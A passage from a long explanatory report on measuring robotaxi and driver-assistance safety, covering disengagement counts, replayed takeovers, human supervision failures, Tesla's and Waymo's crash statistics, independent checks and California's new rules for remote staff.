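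The rule also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same. Companies keep changing the software, and strictly speaking each new version has no record of its own. Engineers reasonably treat most of the old evidence as still valid after a small change. But an update can introduce a fault even in a system with a long record, as happened in 2025 when a Waymo release made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

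Tesla's six billion supervised miles are more than 20 times the distance Kalra and Paddock called for. But the rule of three, applied to those miles, gives an upper limit on the crash rate of the software and driver combined, not of the software alone.

### Counting takeovers

A company's test cars log every takeover, so it can see much that doesn't appear in the crash record. California made companies report some of these takeovers each year as disengagements, which it defined as cases where the technology failed or where safety required the test driver to take manual control immediately.

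People used the reports to rank companies, dividing each company's miles by its disengagements. In the filings for 2019, Baidu came first with one disengagement per 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo with one per 13,219. But Baidu's rate was based on only six disengagements in 108,300 miles. With so few events, its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere between one per 8,000 miles and one per 49,000, a range that includes Waymo's.

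The bigger problem, which more miles would not have fixed, is that the disengagement count depends heavily on a company's own choices. A company will record fewer disengagements if it tests on wide suburban roads rather than downtown, and more if it tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt rather than wait, even though taking over early makes testing safer. Companies also decided for themselves which takeovers had been necessary for safety. And if the software made a mistake that the driver didn't notice, and luck prevented a crash, the mistake was not counted.

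California dropped the reports in April 2026. Companies now report system failures in which the test driver had to take over. For cars still in testing, they also report hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer. This definition leaves companies less room to decide what counts. The measure is still partial because it misses errors that don't involve hard braking, such as driving smoothly into a closed lane.

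Takeover counts from private owners would be even harder to interpret, because owners switch the software off when it is about to hit something, but also when it drives too slowly, uses an odd lane or annoys the driver behind.

### Replaying a takeover in simulation

To learn whether a takeover mattered, engineers simulate what the car would have done without it. They replay the recorded scene up to the moment the person stepped in, let the driving software continue from there, and check whether the simulated car hits anything and how hard.

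Suppose a test car is travelling at 25 mph when the safety driver brakes for a van that has stopped 20 metres ahead. In the replay, the software starts braking half a second later than the person did. The car covers 5.6 metres in that time and needs about 9 more to stop, so it stops more than 5 metres short of the van, which means the takeover was unnecessary. If the software had started braking 1.1 seconds later than the person, the car would have hit the van at about 9 mph.

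The van is an easy case because it doesn't move. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying recorded data isn't enough because the surrounding traffic doesn't respond to the simulated car. If a cyclist swerved around the test car when it braked, the cyclist will swerve in the replay even if the simulated car is somewhere else. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which the other road users react. The result then depends on how realistic those reactions are. If the simulated drivers always brake in time, the software will look safer than it is.

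A 2020 Waymo paper by Schwall and colleagues covered 6.1 million miles with trained safety drivers around Phoenix and 65,000 driverless miles. The paper lists 47 contacts with other road users or objects. Eighteen happened on the road. The other 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if a safety driver had not intervened, so counting only the real contacts would have left out more than half of the total.

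That ratio is much lower than the 99 to 1 in the invented example, partly because safety drivers can't prevent many of the minor bumps that other people cause. It is also a best case, because the company had the recordings, wanted to know the answer and published it.

Replays start from takeovers, so they can't find mistakes that the supervisor also missed. Waymo looks for those with what it calls a critic, a separate AI system that searches the fleet's real and simulated driving for bad behaviour. The critic can only flag mistakes it recognises, and it may share some of the driving software's blind spots.

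### How well people supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge explained why supervising an automated system is hard. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, including noticing when the machine fails. But people are poor at watching something that almost never goes wrong, and Bainbridge cited research in which attention faded within about half an hour. Supervisors also get less practice at the skills they will need in an emergency.

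Better automation can therefore make supervision worse. In the table above, the software in the second row is ten times as good as in the first, but the crash rate is the same because the supervisor is less alert.

The best-known failure of supervision happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and its prediction of her path. Uber had also designed the software to delay hard braking for a second after it detected an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act during that second. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on a phone. Vasquez had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and looked up only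 about a second before the crash.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its safety drivers and for doing too little about their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

Drivers who are watching the road can also fail to intervene. In a test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-one hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but they apparently expected the car to avoid the object. Gaze-tracking cameras can't detect this kind of failure.

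Drivers can get worse at supervising with experience. In 2024 IIHS, the insurers' road safety institute, reported on 14 volunteers who drove for a month with Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. They set off 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles, roughly one every three miles. Some learned the timing of the warnings and did just enough to stop them before going back to what they were doing.

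Supervisors miss things on public roads too. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, wrote that companies reported 236 crashes with Tesla driver assistance engaged in July 2026, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported more deaths that November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, and complained that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. The records show that a system was switched on, which doesn't mean it caused the crash, and Tesla's customers drive an enormous distance. But the records also show that we can't assume the person always steps in.

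The share of software errors a supervisor catches depends on the person, the length of the shift and the quality of the software, so nobody can assume a figure for it and use the number of crashes to calculate the software's error rate.

### What else leaves with the supervisor

Removing the safety driver also changes the system, because the software and remote staff must then do everything the driver did, including taking control when the software fails. In the 2021 Pony.ai crash, a safety driver would probably have taken the wheel when the software shut down, and the company would have recorded a disengagement instead of a crash.

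The software also has to drive more cautiously when nobody is there to brake if it makes a mistake. At a confusing junction, a supervised car can keep going, but a driverless one may have to stop and ask for help, which can block the street. Test miles in which the software hands control to the driver when it can't handle a situation can't show how often a driverless version would get stuck.

An employee in the car does small jobs besides driving, such as shutting a door that a rider left open, and the test record does not include them.

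Tesla's Cybercab makes this problem worse because the two-seater has no steering wheel or pedals, so a firefighter who climbs in can't drive it away. At the company's shareholder meeting, chief executive Elon Musk said that Tesla staff move stuck cars remotely and that software to let owners recover them is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He also said Tesla would sell a few Cybercabs that month.

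### Tesla's robotaxis, June 2025 to December 2026

Tesla is the clearest test case because it is trying to turn driver assistance into a driverless service in public. It began with about a dozen Model Y cars in Austin, each with an observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). In December 2025 Electrek reported the first sighting of one with nobody in the front, and on 22 January 2026 Tesla began removing the observers.

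| Date | Driverless service | Driverless miles so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Some cars in Austin | Few |
| April | Dallas and Houston added | Not published |
| July | Miami, Orlando and Tampa added | 380,000 |
| 3 September | Cybercabs start in Austin | Over 1 million |
| End of September | Same six areas | Almost 2 million |
| Early December | Eight cities in Texas and Florida | 10 million, according to Tesla |

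Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports the April launches. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports the July launches and shows that cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers. The September mileages come from James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026) and 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026), which gives the end-of-quarter total in kilometres.

The December total of 10 million miles is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. Nine weeks at 558,000 miles, the most Tesla has reported for any week, would have brought September's two million to only about seven million. Either the pace rose sharply at the end or the 10 million includes miles of some other kind.

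The size of the driverless fleet is just as uncertain. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reported that an analyst on Tesla's July earnings call asked why the cars were still "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds". Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, answered that a few vehicles can cover a lot of miles, and Musk said Tesla was balancing growth against safety. In January, Tesla had planned to be in seven new metropolitan areas by the end of June, but in July it was still preparing in Phoenix, one of the seven. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors by 20 August.

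The federal regulator, NHTSA, estimates the number of cars at 1,000, counting Model Ys and Cybercabs together, in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). This is the notice of a petition, backed by three video links, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. But a month earlier, when only a small number of Cybercabs were in service, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) gave the same round figure for Cybercabs alone. The figure probably isn't a count of cars carrying riders.

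For crashes, Fortune (2026) worked out that the monitored fleet had 14 in roughly 800,000 miles by mid-January. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, has since counted 43 in the reports to NHTSA. Monitors were aboard in 19 of them and 24 were driverless, nine of those between May and July and 15 in August and September. Matching these counts to the published mileages gives rough rates:

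| Period | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Driverless, to July 2026 | 9 | 380,000 | 42,000 |
| Driverless, August and September 2026 | 15 | About 1.6 million | 107,000 |

These figures suggest that the driverless cars' mileage grew faster than their crashes, contrary to Motorhead's argument that crashes have grown faster than miles. Their mileage roughly quadrupled, while their crashes less than doubled. With only 24 crashes, chance could account for part of the change. The newest cars were also the most exposed to risk, and Cybercabs had eight crashes in about their first two months, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*.

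The table does not show that the cars got safer once the monitors left, because the software, the streets and the hours of service also changed. More importantly, the first row leaves out every crash that a monitor prevented. If monitors had prevented three crashes for each one that happened, the cars would have crashed every 14,000 miles without them. Tesla knows the true number but, as Electrek complains, has consistently refused to share data on how often people intervened.

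Tesla says its driverless service caused no injuries, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October, but Motorhead found a driverless crash in the August and September reports that put somebody in hospital. It isn't clear which crashes Tesla's total covers. It may leave out those that Tesla blames on another driver, or those in which a remote worker was driving. Even if there were no injuries, that would prove little, because Tesla would need about 3.9 million miles without one to show that it was no worse than average, at the rate Kalra and Paddock used of 77 injuries per 100 million miles. It had almost certainly driven fewer than that by 18 October.

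Crash counts can also obscure supervision by remote workers. In May 2026, newly unredacted reports revealed two low-speed crashes in which a person was driving the car remotely while a monitor sat behind the wheel (O'Kane, 2026, *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*). Motorhead now counts five crashes of this kind, three of them since 22 January. In four, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the remote driver took control. Tesla still marked its automated system as engaged in all five.

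Senator Markey asked for details of every crash in which a remote worker played a part. Tesla did not answer that question in its letter. By Motorhead's count, at least two such crashes had already happened when Tesla wrote it.

### The "false summit"

In August 2026 Waymo described the idea that a company can reach full autonomy simply by improving a driver assistance system as a "false summit", a ridge that looks like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches it. It argued that a system matures only when it alone is responsible for the driving, and that driverless operation exposes situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo didn't name Tesla, but Lambert pointed out that Tesla is trying to reach full autonomy by improving its driver assistance system.

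Waymo has a commercial reason to say so. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) noted that the standards Waymo wants would favour a company with its head start, and that rapid progress in AI could still open a faster route.

Tesla's case rests on scale. According to AlphaStreet's transcript of an October 2025 earnings call, Musk argued that millions of Teslas already on the road could become fully self-driving with a software update. Customers held 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions by the end of September 2026. A situation that comes up once in a million miles would have occurred about 6,000 times in six billion miles, while Waymo's fleet encounters it roughly five times a week. Tesla may also get an example of something the software did badly each time an owner takes over. If the software learns to handle enough of these, it should need less preparation in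 each new city.

Supervised miles can teach software a great deal, but because of the masking problem, they don't show when it has learned enough to drive alone. Tesla seems to accept this in practice, since it kept monitors in its Austin cars for seven months even though its customers had driven billions of supervised miles.

Waymo's claim can be read in two ways. Tesla's driverless miles already count against the stronger reading, that software from a driver assistance system can never drive alone, because Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of the software it sells to customers. The weaker reading, that supervised miles can't show when the software is ready, is much better supported. Some of the evidence comes from Waymo itself, whose driverless cars drove into closed lanes even after years of supervised driving on freeways.

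The freeway record is awkward for Waymo too, because driverless experience and a software update didn't cure the fault either.

A company could test how well its supervised driving predicts driverless safety. Before removing the monitors in a city, it would simulate what would have happened if they had not taken over, and publish the crash rate it expected without them. After a few million driverless miles, it would compare the forecast with the actual rate. If such forecasts kept proving accurate, supervised miles would become real evidence of readiness, at least for the kinds of crash that happen often enough to measure. Tesla's launches in new cities would suit this test, but Tesla would have to publish its intervention data.

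## What the driverless crash record shows

Miles driven without a supervisor don't have the masking problem, because nobody is there to prevent the software's crashes. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

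| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

Waymo states the percentages and the differences, and the counts can be calculated from them. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not in the human rate, which makes little difference because the human rate is based on billions of miles.

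In February 2026 Waymo claimed 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. Its figure was 92% for miles driven to December 2025, and Waymo (2026) reports 94% for the 220 million miles to March 2026. The December and March figures both imply three serious crashes, so Waymo seems to have added none between those dates, while the number expected from human drivers rose by about 20.

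Some recent serious crashes may be missing. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report lists it as serious, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three missing cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

### How the comparison works

Counting every reported crash would make robotaxis look misleadingly dangerous compared with human drivers. Until a 2025 rule change, companies had to report even trivial scrapes, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Few people would report such a minor collision to the police. Waymo's main comparison therefore uses outcomes that are recorded in much the same way for robotaxis and human drivers, such as injuries and inflated airbags.

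NHTSA estimates that people also leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68 to correct for this. Without the correction, the 1,024 expected crashes would fall to about 696, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for airbags or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

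The correction matters more for Waymo's September 2026 claim that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That figure is the difference between 1,024 and 183, counting one injured person per crash. It isn't a minimum, because the difference would be about 513 without the estimated correction.

The human crash rate also has to come from similar streets. Waymo uses state records of crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It then weights the rate towards the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If people do 20% of their driving downtown, the city's average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8.

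A subtler error is to compare a rate that counts crashes with one that counts crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's crash rate is like the second figure, because the other car usually belongs to someone else. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the lower number makes the fleet look about 70% worse than it is.

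Waymo includes crashes whoever was at fault. The human figures include blameless drivers too, and fault is often a matter for lawyers.

For injury crashes, the calculation is then short:

Waymo: 183 / 271.3 = 0.67 per million miles

Human drivers: 1,024 / 271.3 = 3.77 per million miles

Rate ratio: 0.67 / 3.77 = 0.18

A ratio of 0.18 is an 82% reduction. The human rate would have to be 5.6 times too high before the advantage disappeared.

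### Which crashes Waymo avoids

Kusano and other Waymo researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. At 7.1 million miles they found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. Their 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The newest figures show the same pattern:

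| Injury crashes to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 15 | 404 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, where its advantage over human drivers is smallest because a car can do little about the driver behind it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is evidence against the common suspicion that robotaxis cause rear-end crashes by braking for no reason.

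### Checks from outside the company

Waymo's own researchers did most of this work. In January 2026 Bloomberg published an article by David Zipper arguing that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Henry Liu, one of the experts Zipper quoted, said he had seen no unbiased analysis and that the raw data wasn't available.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download the crash data. Federal rules require Waymo to report crashes, so it can't simply leave out a bad one. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, regularly goes through the reports and has occasionally found errors. The newsletter's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* found that the typical crash involved a Waymo obeying traffic rules and a human driver breaking them.

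The mileage is harder to check. Waymo supplies it voluntarily, and outsiders have to trust it, although California's filings offer a partial check.

The best independent test came in July 2026 from IIHS, where Teoh works, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The researchers took every company's reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes with the automation off, and incidents that weren't really crashes or weren't on public roads. They then read the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. An inflated airbag was enough to count, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left was not.

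Driverless Waymos had 64 crashes that passed this test in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. With 64 crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from 59% to 75%. The method is also biased against Waymo, because it counts Waymo crashes that should be reported but only human crashes that were reported, and about half of all human crashes go unreported.

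IIHS found large differences between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two comparisons use different measures, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting may explain the city's result in the IIHS study.

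San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers, so an error in the city's human crash rate would also make the headline figure wrong. That rate, 6.71 per million miles, is over three times the rate in Phoenix. Without San Francisco, the reduction is still 73%, with 127 crashes against an expected 471.

Insurance claims offer another check because they don't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which other people make against a vehicle's insurer. Di Lillo and colleagues published the first study in 2024. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers from the same postcodes, and no bodily injury claims.

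A follow-up study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo's staff took part in both studies, so neither is fully independent. But other people's lawyers and insurers decide when to file a claim, and an injured person has good reason to file one.

The written accounts in the federal reports call for more caution, because the companies write them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used an AI model to read the accounts of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS). In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised only seven of these from the text.

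Jang therefore used the contact points to decide which car hit the other. In the more serious rear-end crashes, robotaxis were the striking car about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often. This result agrees with that of IIHS researchers, who had read the text.

### Better drivers and newer cars

The average for human drivers includes drunk, tired and distracted ones. Streetsblog USA, which covers walking, cycling and public transport, called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline about the IIHS study. Waymo answers that the comparison is meant to show the effect of replacing today's human driving with its cars, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

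The size of the gap makes this less of a problem. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, they would still have had 512 where Waymo had 183. The follow-up insurance study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety features. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

Taxi drivers would be a natural comparison, since they do the same work. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had a significantly higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other hired cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says the claim is wrong. By Waymo's count, its cars go about 90 million miles between serious crashes, so the New York fleet would have to go even farther between them for the claim to be true. The two sides may define a serious crash differently.

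### Empty cars and easier conditions

A robotaxi often has nobody in it, so a crash can injure fewer people. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 44% of those with a passenger in the robotaxi injured someone, compared with 14% of those where it was empty. Empty cars explained about 42% of the difference between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes that injured someone.

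Under a rough adjustment for empty seats, in which all of Waymo's crashes injure people as often as those with a passenger aboard, its injury crashes would rise by about 56%, from 183 to 285. That is still 72% below the human figure. Waymo adds that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. They went off in its own cars 0.05 times per million miles, compared with 1.06 for human drivers, so empty seats can't explain the whole gap.

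Critics also point out that robotaxis can avoid bad conditions. Weighting by area accounts for the difference between quiet and busy streets, but not for weather or time of day, because states publish human mileage only as annual averages. A Waymo may stay parked in heavy fog while people drive through it and crash. Time of day could bias the result the other way, because crash rates are higher late at night and a taxi fleet that works late faces more risk than the average driver. Nobody has measured the net effect of these biases.

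### Deaths

By early 2026 two people had died in crashes that involved a Waymo. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars at a traffic light, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed the rider.

Both crashes meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash, so they are probably two of the three serious crashes in its record. If so, there was at most one other fatal crash in the five areas by the end of June, unless a police report is missing.

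Americans have 1.26 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, or about one every 80 million miles. According to The Argument, Zipper compared Waymo's miles per fatal crash with human drivers' miles per death, and also got the human figure wrong. Human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles when their crashes are counted the same way as Waymo's.

At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about 4.8 fatal crashes. A fleet as dangerous as the average would have two or fewer about 14% of the time, so two deaths don't prove that Waymo prevents deaths. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, which makes it a poor match for city streets.

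Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. That gives Waymo a third of one death and a seventh of the other, or 0.47 in total, over about 127 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.6 over that distance. The Argument acknowledges that even this comparison has too little data, and bases its case on airbag deployments and serious injuries.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate fatality comparison because it says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its researchers have instead reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest fewer deaths, but they depend on the company's own simulator.

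### Software that changes during the study

Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software. Koopman argues that if the school-bus violations were new in 2025, they undermine the use of the older miles as evidence.

Waymo replies that researchers often pool different versions of a safety technology, even from several manufacturers, and that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. The published totals can still be used to check the latest three months. The cumulative reduction in injury crashes was 82% at the end of March and still 82% three months and 51 million miles later. Allowing for rounding, the reduction in those three months alone must have been between about 80% and 85%. A general decline in driving quality would have shown up in these figures, but a new fault that rarely injures anybody would not.

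Koopman also thinks Waymo's claims are overstated and that it will be years before anyone knows the net effect on safety at scale. He is right about deaths, but the IIHS study supports Waymo on injuries, and even a large error in the human injury rate would leave Waymo with an advantage. He expects the public to judge robotaxis by individual incidents rather than by averages, and the reaction to the school buses suggests he is right.

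### What the miles measure

Waymo's crash rate reflects its whole operation. The software drove the cars, but it had stored maps and could request help from remote agents, and managers could restrict where it drove. Waymo barred its cars from flood-prone streets in April 2026, and preventing any crashes there would also have lowered the rate. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely.

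A city deciding whether to admit Waymo can use the company's crash figure as it stands, because the city would get the software together with the people, maps and operating limits that support it. The figure is a poor guide to how the software would do without that support. If a carmaker put the software in private cars, with no service area and nobody to answer questions, the cars would meet conditions in which Waymo has never let it drive alone. No amount of mileage from the present service can show how it would do there, because every mile was driven with the support in place.

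The record also covers only part of the service. Waymo publishes comparisons for five areas, leaving out ten of the 15 cities where it carries the public. The comparisons also exclude freeways, so they don't cover the closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars entered.

### What crash rates miss

None of the school-bus violations caused a collision, so they don't count toward the crash rate. Koopman thinks a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

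Crash statistics also leave out blocked roads, so they don't include the ambulance that a stalled Waymo delayed during the San Francisco power cut. If a car runs into a stopped Waymo, Waymo counts the crash. But if a driver swerves round the Waymo and hits a cyclist, the comparison leaves that crash out, because police records don't list vehicles that made no contact. The same rule applies to human drivers, but they rarely get confused and stop in a lane.

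Near misses would give an earlier warning than crashes because they are much more common. Waymo's sensors record them, but the company doesn't publish them, and there is no rate for human drivers to compare them with. Crash totals also don't show how cautiously a car was driving beforehand. The Santa Monica collision, for example, counts as one crash with a minor injury.

A single fault that causes many crashes is the hardest risk to allow for. The confidence ranges assume that crashes happen independently, as they roughly do among human drivers, but robotaxis share software, so one bad update can affect every car at once. If an update caused one serious crash per million miles, a fleet driving five million miles a week would have five in the first week, more than in Waymo's whole record to June 2026. No update in those years had such an effect, which gives some reassurance that this is unlikely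 but doesn't rule out a fault in the next one.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Waymo's results don't carry over to other companies, and Cruise is the clearest example. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco for human Uber drivers and for the first driverless miles there:

| San Francisco | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
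| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber drivers | 139 million | 15.5 |
| Test cars with safety drivers | 9.2 million | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 1.0 million | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless tests | 0.46 million | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless service | 0.27 million | 63.9 |

These rates include minor crashes. Waymo's is based on only about 14 crashes, too few to tell whether it differs from the Uber drivers' rate. Cruise's rate was about four times as high as Waymo's in the same city. The test cars' rate reflects the performance of both the software and the safety drivers.

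The main obstacle to calculating crash rates for current robotaxi companies is missing mileage data, because American rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox from 2021 to 2024 but couldn't calculate a rate from them. Some of those crashes may have happened with a person supervising.

The rough crash rates for Tesla's driverless cars can't be compared with Waymo's injury rates, because most of those crashes were minor. A fair human benchmark would also need Tesla's miles in each area, since the human injury rate varies more than threefold between Waymo's cities.

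For Tesla's earlier months, the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate is a guess. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* explains that the federal crash data leaves out Tesla robotaxis with a safety driver behind the wheel, so the rate has to exclude those cars' miles, which Tesla hasn't published.

Searching the federal data for driverless crashes can also give misleading results, because companies record the type of driver differently. Waymo enters "none", whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only the reports marked "none" for 2021 to 2024 gave 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

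Towing is an equally unreliable sign of a bad crash. The full set of reports includes 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Robotaxis are usually the ones hit, so damage doesn't explain the difference. Companies tow cars that can't restart their automated driving, even if the damage is slight.

This evidence does not allow a comparison with the Chinese services. The IIHS and Jang studies use federal reports that cover American roads, so they exclude Baidu's, Pony.ai's and WeRide's rides in China. Totals from the companies would not be enough, because a comparison would also need a human benchmark from the same Chinese cities, with the same definition of an injury crash.

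Even for Waymo, outside checks are getting harder. IIHS staff read the reports by hand, which Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable as the fleets grow. Jang's AI model is faster, but it matched the recorded crash type only 74% of the time. IIHS wants better national data on crashes and miles before relying on the system to monitor a large expansion.

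## Legal rules for remote staff and driverless fleets

California has begun to collect some of the data that outside researchers lack. On 28 April 2026 the state's DMV adopted its biggest revision of the automated-vehicle rules since it first allowed driverless cars in 2018. The new rules also define the jobs of remote staff and let the DMV limit a fleet without shutting it down. They affect much of the American industry, because California accounts for more than half of Waymo's rides.

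### Two remote jobs with different duties

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote driver as anyone outside the driver's seat who performs any part of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time. A remote assistant may advise the car, give it new goals or alert it that it needs to reach a safe stop, but may not drive it.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
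| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal permit from the DMV | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Valid, and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one point, no injury crash at fault, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No state standard |
| Training | Company certifies the person for each task | Company certifies the person for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must explain how it limits it | No rule |

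California DMV's January draft, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), sets out the remote driver's duties in full. The previous draft would have required permits for remote assistants too. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), companies objected that assistants don't perform the driving task, and the DMV agreed, adding that assistants change jobs too often for individual permits to be practical. However, the DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), mentions permits for both jobs.

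According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV told legislative staff that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo's Philippine centres can go on serving California. The paper also notes that remote drivers of robotaxis have no limit on their working hours. Remote drivers of heavy lorries, by comparison, may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift, and conventional taxi drivers must take a six-hour break after 12 hours at the wheel.

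The line between remote assistance and remote driving is still open to argument. Waymo doesn't count an assistant prompting a stranded car to creep forward at 2 mph as remote driving, but California's definition covers performing even part of the driving task. If the DMV counted these prompts as remote driving, the assistants would need permits and clean driving records.

Both kinds of worker must be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop, and they must follow police instructions. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same duties to commercial fleets.

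The rules require a company to explain to the DMV how it decides how many assistants to have available, but they set no minimum number per car. Its application for driverless operation must also give the average and maximum delay between car and assistant, and describe the tests that show the service can cope with it. The rules set no limit on that delay. Tesla and Aurora gave Senator Markey no delay figures, but they would have to include them in an application to the DMV.

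### Emergency calls, closed areas and police notices

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to certify that they run a free telephone line for emergency services whenever their cars are on the road. Someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Firefighters or police officers beside a car must be able to reach the same staff within 30 seconds through its voice link.

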